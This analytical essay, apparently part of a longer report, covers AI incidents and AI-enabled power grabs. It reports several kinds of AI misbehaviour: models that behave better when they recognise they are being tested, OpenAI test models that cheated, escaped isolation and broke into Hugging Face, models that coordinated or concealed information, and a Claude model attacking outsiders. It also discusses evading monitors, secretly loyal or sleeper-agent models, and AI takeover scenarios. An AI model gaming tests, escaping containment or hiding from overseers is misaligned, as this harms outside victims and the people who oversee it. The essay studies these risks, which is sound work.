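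Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models' acts are on record, but the improvement could reflect either better training or a greater awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because a model that harms people whenever it wrongly takes them for a simulation is dangerous whatever its aims. Good behavior is much weaker evidence of safety when the model has recognized that it is being tested.

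### What developers did after they found misbehavior

In July 2026, several OpenAI models that the company was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to attempts to cheat on the test. It was not a bid for power, and the models concealed little from OpenAI. Their reasoning text plainly described much of what they were doing, but OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on those tests.

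The failure happened partly because people didn't recognize the significance of what they had already seen. An internal team noticed some of the behavior in late May, about seven weeks before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that team's observations meant. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using lessons from the same incident, so the estimate is probably too favorable.

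Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted even though this delayed its own work. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind in late August. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Several safety experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had promised to pause development.

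The pause didn't last. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes as much more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that the company had paused training a second time by the end of that month. Exposure stopped a particular set of training runs and made the company more careful, but the company kept building more capable systems.

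UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which its models had got into outside organizations' systems.

The public knows about such incidents only if the companies or their victims report them. *AIPolitics 25* distinguishes two of OpenAI's disclosures. On 20 July, OpenAI revealed earlier escapes that nobody outside the company had discovered. A day later, it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, after Hugging Face had gone public and called the police. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret.

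Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, points out in an analysis by the think tank CNAS (2026) that companies have less reason to report failures that harm nobody outside the company. The analysis warns that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its systems had coordinated with each other or concealed information during testing, according to AP's *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026). Humans can also hide things from the public. That same month, Irwin cited a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks about another incident, involving a German website, and kept it quiet.

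### Whether a warning shot would lead to action

In AI safety, a warning shot is an incident that publicly shows the danger of misaligned AI while the damage is still limited. Some people hope that one would persuade governments where abstract arguments haven't. OpenAI itself used the term for the July incident, and *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, told policymakers to treat it as "a clear warning shot".

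The hope rests on the reasonable view that governments are much better at responding to something that has happened than at preparing for something that might. Even people who currently oppose strict rules sometimes say they would accept them if they saw stronger evidence.

Skeptics reply that when nothing terrible comes of an incident, one person will call it a narrow escape and another will call it a bug that engineers have since fixed. People can also get used to near misses, so a series of them without a disaster may leave the public less worried than before. In a forecasting study that involved the psychologist Philip Tetlock, skeptics of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They said they would raise it only to 0.25 percent after escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have assumed that the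 public would react strongly and reduce the danger, so the small increase isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

Earlier incidents support the skeptics. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several that drew little lasting response in Washington. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks, and the main result was one congressional hearing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, deep inside a 244-page document, Anthropic disclosed an escape by Mythos Preview.

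The essay suggests that the July incident may have got people's attention partly because a company with authority said it mattered. This fits the difference between available information and a public signal, since anyone could have read the 244 pages but nobody could assume that others had. But the July incident was also more serious and had a named victim, so its presentation may not be the main reason people noticed.

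Within two days of OpenAI's admission, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records.

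The pace had slowed by early September, when Irwin found Congress occupied with other things and half of it on holiday. By the middle of the month the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, and its chairman said Altman had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China.

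That disagreement resembles the coordination problem that opponents of a power grab face. A country that would slow down if its rival did may keep going if it expects to be the only one slowing down, even if both recognize the danger. Companies are in a similar position, which could explain why their leaders ask for rules that would bind everyone, though they may also hope to shape the rules in their own favor. More evidence of misalignment wouldn't solve this by itself, but it might help if it were so public that each side knew the other was alarmed too.

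Self-interest also makes warnings easier to dismiss. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson of the July incident is how self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. Citizens in Miller's model discount the opposition's warnings for a similar reason. An insider who gives something up may be more convincing. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September, and that people close to the talks said the main impetus was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

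A warning shot can start a political response, but the months after July suggest that the result depends heavily on what people already believed and had prepared. In Fearon's account, citizens do better when they have agreed in advance which act calls for resistance. Governments could decide now which kinds of AI incident would trigger an investigation or a pause. OpenAI had such a rule for its own models, but outsiders still had to argue about whether the July incident met it.

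### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever plotted against them. Concealment would not matter in that case, because the AIs would have no plot to hide.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but institutions also need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce and pass on its ideas. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. States funded by oil give some idea of what might follow, since governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes can often ignore them.

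The losses could then reinforce each other. People who earn less have less political influence, so governments write rules that suit the owners of AI systems, and those rules speed up the replacement of workers. Meanwhile, AI-made media may make the change seem normal or desirable. Each decision can make sense for the person making it. A manager who insists on human judgment may lose business to a competitor who doesn't, even if both would prefer people to stay in charge.

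This looks a lot like executive aggrandizement, since no single step is an obvious moment to resist. But there is no executive whose motives could be hidden, so better monitoring of AI systems for hidden aims wouldn't reveal the problem.

Critics doubt that this could happen if every AI system faithfully did what its owner wanted. People who saw that they were losing influence could ask their own AI systems how to stop it, and politicians could win votes by promising to stop it. Shareholders would still own the companies. These critics think it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power, which is a more familiar danger. Defenders reply that faithful systems would also serve people's short-term and conflicting wishes, and that good advice doesn't help a person who can't get everyone else to follow it too.

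Past power grabs support part of each side's argument. People can watch their influence shrink for years without stopping it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But in each case a particular leader or party gained the power that others lost, which fits the critics' expectation that power would pass to some group of humans. That also meant Hungarians had someone to vote against in 2026. People facing gradual disempowerment would have no single incumbent to remove, and would first have to agree on which of many useful changes to give up.

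## How AI could replace the people a power grab depends on

A leader who tries to seize power needs other people to carry out his orders. Soldiers had to keep Tunisia's legislators out of parliament, and election officials had to announce Maduro's false result. In Seoul, some of Yoon's soldiers stalled or refused orders while legislators gathered to vote against him. If AI could do these jobs, a leader would depend on fewer people who might refuse.

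### How officials restrain a ruler

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, describe a ruler who needs administrators, such as police officers and soldiers, to carry out his policies. If he orders something illegal, such as torturing his opponents, each administrator decides how much effort to put in. Effort brings her some benefit, but also a heavier punishment if the ruler loses power and a later government holds her to account.

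Her risk depends on her colleagues. If they all work hard, the ruler will probably survive and nobody will prosecute her. If they drag their feet, he is more likely to fall, and anyone who worked hard will be in trouble. Each administrator therefore wants to work hard only if she expects the others to, much as Fearon's citizens protest only if they expect a crowd. Her payoff from carrying out an illegal order is

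P(e) − T(ē)K(e),

where P is the benefit from her own effort e, K is her punishment if someone holds her to account, and T is the chance of that, which falls as the average effort ē rises. She works harder until a little more effort would add as much expected punishment as benefit.

In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, P is 2e − e²/2, K is e/2 + e², and T falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as average effort rises from 0 to 2. Administrators put an effort of 2 into any legal policy, but an illegal policy has two stable outcomes.

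| What administrators expect of each other | Effort | Chance of punishment | Largest gain from breaking the law that the ruler will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-dragging | 0.59 | 84% | 1.41 |
| Hard work | 1.88 | 3% | 0.12 |

The ruler in the example values a unit of effort as much as moving policy one unit closer to his ideal. He obeys the law if breaking it would lose him more effort than it would gain him in policy. The penalties are the same in both rows, so his reason to obey comes mostly from what administrators expect of each other. Dragu and Polborn chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and didn't estimate them from any country's data.

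Well-known legal limits can help administrators coordinate on stalling. If it is common knowledge that torture is illegal, a police officer who is ordered to torture someone can expect her colleagues to stall too. This can work even without citizen protests, because she only needs to fear what a later government might do.

But a ruler can look for violations that officials will tolerate. Suppose his ideal policy is 3, the legal limit is 1.8, and administrators work hard on anything up to 2 but slow down beyond that. A policy of 2 is worth 0.88 to him, compared with 0.8 for obeying the law and 0.59 for his ideal policy, so he breaks the law slightly. Dragu and Polborn expect rulers to try other methods too, such as keeping illegal orders secret, appointing relatives who would fall from power with them anyway, and writing vague emergency clauses into the constitution. Article 80 of Tunisia's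 constitution gave Kais Saied's soldiers a similar excuse, though he didn't write the article.

The argument also assumes that the ruler can't change the legal limit. That assumption is reasonable for the basic human rights Dragu and Polborn have in mind, but much less so for executive aggrandizement. Orbán could rewrite the constitution, so officials who carried out his changes were mostly obeying the law.

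In *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, Apolte (2022) considers the judges, commanders and agency heads a leader needs when he breaks the constitution. These officials gain if enough of them follow him and may lose their jobs if too few do. Even a willing official may fail, because her subordinates can quietly undermine an illegal order. Apolte assumes that if n officials want to follow the leader, a share εⁿ of them succeed, where ε is the chance that one official acting alone would succeed. If ε is 0.9, about 59 percent of five willing officials succeed, but only 12 percent of twenty. A democracy is therefore safer when the leader needs many officials.

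Apolte doesn't discuss AI, but AI subordinates that always carried out their orders would raise ε to 1, and the share who succeed would stay at 100 percent however many officials were involved. AI workers also have no pensions to lose and no fear of prison, so the threat of punishment in Dragu and Polborn's account wouldn't affect them.

### Three ways AI could remove the check

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could eventually let one person or a small group seize control of a country with hardly any human help. This is a forecast about systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Forethought said in April 2025 that such systems would be far more capable than any that existed then. Models have improved a lot since, but no leader has yet staged a coup with an AI workforce.

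One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. A president has to earn and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but a developer could build loyalty into a machine. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival rushes to buy robots that obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. The robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units couldn't or didn't intervene.

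Another risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could do the same to their successors, until an army bought systems that would side with him in a coup. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which is some evidence for part of this scenario. But Forethought describes the deception that developers could train into models in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Secret loyalties and the methods for finding them will probably both become more sophisticated, and we don't know which will have the advantage.

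The last is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to compete. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and as AI takes over research, fewer employees may need access to the best systems. Forethought noted in 2025 that only three companies had ever led a difficult science benchmark. That is evidence that a few companies dominate, but each of them still employed many people who could use its models and object to what their bosses were doing.

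The three factors can reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. The head of an AI company could use openly loyal systems inside the company to build secretly loyal ones for its customers.

### AI in the hands of an aggrandizing leader

AI could also help with executive aggrandizement, even without replacing soldiers. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they have too few staff. With cheap AI workers, a government could examine the tax returns of every opposition donor while leaving its friends alone. It could also use AI to replace officials in bodies that are supposed to restrain it, such as an electoral commission. In 1993, Guatemala's electoral tribunal refused to organize the elections that President Serrano wanted. A commission run by AI that followed his orders might have organized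 them.

Forethought also expects AI to help leaders with strategy. A leader could use it to plan campaigns, target propaganda, find weak points in the constitution and choose steps that he can plausibly deny are part of a power grab. This seems a smaller change than replacing soldiers, because leaders already do these things well with human lawyers and pollsters. Fidesz, for example, designed its electoral system without AI. Better propaganda may not achieve much either, because the excuses in Bor and Mazepus's experiments changed support for a power grab only a little, though an AI system could keep talking to each voter for months.

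Controlling what officials expect of each other may matter more. In one scenario, a few plotters hack an AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support. In Dragu and Polborn's terms, officers who would have made little effort now expect everyone else to work hard, so they do too, even if their opinion of the coup hasn't changed.

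### AI systems that act for themselves

In the scenarios discussed so far, a human gives the orders. Some people who worry about misaligned AI think the usual checks on violent takeovers would also fail if AI systems sought power for themselves.

Copies of the same model may share an aim, so even a huge AI conspiracy might not need to recruit anyone who could expose it. Those copies may also write their developer's code, guard its computers and train its next models, which would give one misaligned model a chance to pass its goals on to later ones. Models from rival companies could still disagree, but a deal among four or five factions is much easier to reach than one among thousands of people. The factions wouldn't need to agree on everything, since Spanish conquerors fought each other in both Mexico and Peru and still won.

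People could try to reward an AI system for informing on other systems. But if several systems accused each other, we might be unable to tell which was right. Monitoring is also limited by what people can judge. If a company trains its monitor to flag whatever human reviewers recognize as an attack, that training does little to make it flag attacks too complicated for the reviewers to recognize.

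These are conjectures about systems more capable than today's. The coordination and concealment that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 show that such behavior is possible, but they don't show that models share a long-term aim. Similarity between copies could also help people, because evaluators who find a hidden goal in one copy have good reason to suspect all the others. Catching one disloyal colonel reveals much less about the rest of the army.

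### How AI could help opponents

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favored AI tools that help the public check facts and make forecasts. She also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best models, not only the executive. She likes these ideas partly because they would help against several dangers at once, though she is unsure what deserves priority.

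AI seems well suited to detecting power grabs. A journalist would have needed weeks, and a knowledge of many languages, to check how many European Union countries had combined all the provisions of Hungary's media law. A current model could do much of that work in an afternoon. It could also read an omnibus bill and find the clause that changes who appoints the electoral commission.

It's less clear that AI would help people act together. A million citizens who each ask a chatbot about a new law may all learn that it is dangerous without learning that the others have asked. Readers of Népszabadság's front page knew that others had seen it too. For a chatbot's findings to have the same effect, someone would have to publish them where people expect everyone else to see them. The government could then call the chatbot biased, as Thaksin's lawyers did with the anticorruption commission.

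Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) provides some evidence about how people use AI for politics now, based on 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About one US conversation in 200 concerned elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000, and more often asked where a candidate stood on an issue. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about one in 50,000. These figures are encouraging, but they come from one company studying its own product. They don't measure whether anyone became better at recognizing a power grab, and a campaign to weaken a court could look like ordinary legal research.

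Nearly everyone, including many people who are now rich or powerful, would lose if a handful of people took control, so opponents should have plenty of allies. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might still fail to act. Events could move too fast for institutions designed for human speeds. A war or mass unemployment might distract people, or they might be unable to tell a permanent transfer of power from ordinary corruption. AI could also make some potential opponents so rich that they see little reason to resist. She imagines elections continuing while a few companies influence who can stand and what voters hear. This is also a forecast, but Hungary already provides an example of an incumbent who holds every election on time.

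### Models that refuse

If AI does take over the work of soldiers and clerks, developers could try to give it their capacity to refuse. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

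An absolute rule forbids Claude to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic wants this rule to decide only flagrant cases, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgment. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

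A self-coup would fail these tests badly, but executive aggrandizement is harder to judge. An elected majority with the votes it needed passed Orbán's constitution, and he published it, so he did fairly well on process and openness. The main objection would have been that he was weakening the courts. A government lawyer could also have asked a model for help with one harmless-looking clause at a time. Anthropic tells Claude that laws can change in ways that concentrate power, so legality alone shouldn't satisfy it. But a model that sees only a clause about judges' retirement age has less information than Hungarians had in 2011. Forethought recommends that companies log requests and review them together, because misuse may be visible only across many sessions.

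A model would also refuse differently from people. Human officials can pretend to obey while doing very little, as some of Yoon's soldiers did. Anthropic's rules against deception leave Claude much less room for that, so it would mostly have to refuse openly. Copies of a model are also likely to make similar decisions. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of complying. All ten will comply only about 11 percent of the time. If the work is instead done by ten copies of a model that has the same 80 percent chance of complying, and the copies always act alike, all ten will comply 80 percent of the time.

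Forethought recommends that governments build military systems with AI from several independent companies. This helps only if the leader needs every company's model. If he needs three independent models and each has an 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all three comply falls to 51 percent. But if he can give the whole job to whichever model agrees, his chance of finding one rises to 99 percent.

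The constitution shows what Anthropic intends, but it doesn't show how Claude would respond to a real power grab. Anthropic warns on its current page for the document that Claude's behavior may fall short of it, and that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a UK test, which shows that models sometimes behave in ways their developers don't want. Claude may refuse an improper request from Anthropic, but Anthropic controls the training and could train a different model that would comply.

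*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, observes that this idea of conscientious objection usually applies to people with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. But whether a model has a conscience matters less for stopping a power grab than whether it reliably refuses and whether people know in advance that it will. A public rule could discourage a leader from trying, as well-known legal limits do in Dragu and Polborn's account, but only if he believes that the model will follow the rule and that he can't easily replace the model.

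### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over a developer's right to set such limits. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

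President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation that month, writing that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" behind it, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, this left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

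The government's case rests on whether it can trust Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company. Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The government's side also has a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Forethought counts such executives among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

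Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts Claude can simply stop buying it. Labeling the company a security threat damages its reputation and could drive away other customers. The company fears that the ruling will let the government punish any contractor that refuses its demands.

The San Francisco judge found the first designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September the Washington court upheld the second by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s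 Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute concerned the terms of a contract, not an order that Claude refused, and it isn't evidence that anyone was planning a power grab. But it does test Forethought's argument that contracts could restrain governments because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic drop its terms, but it could make keeping them expensive. Other developers now have a reason to ask for fewer limits, even if Anthropic eventually wins. And a win wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, since Anthropic accepts that the government may take its business elsewhere.
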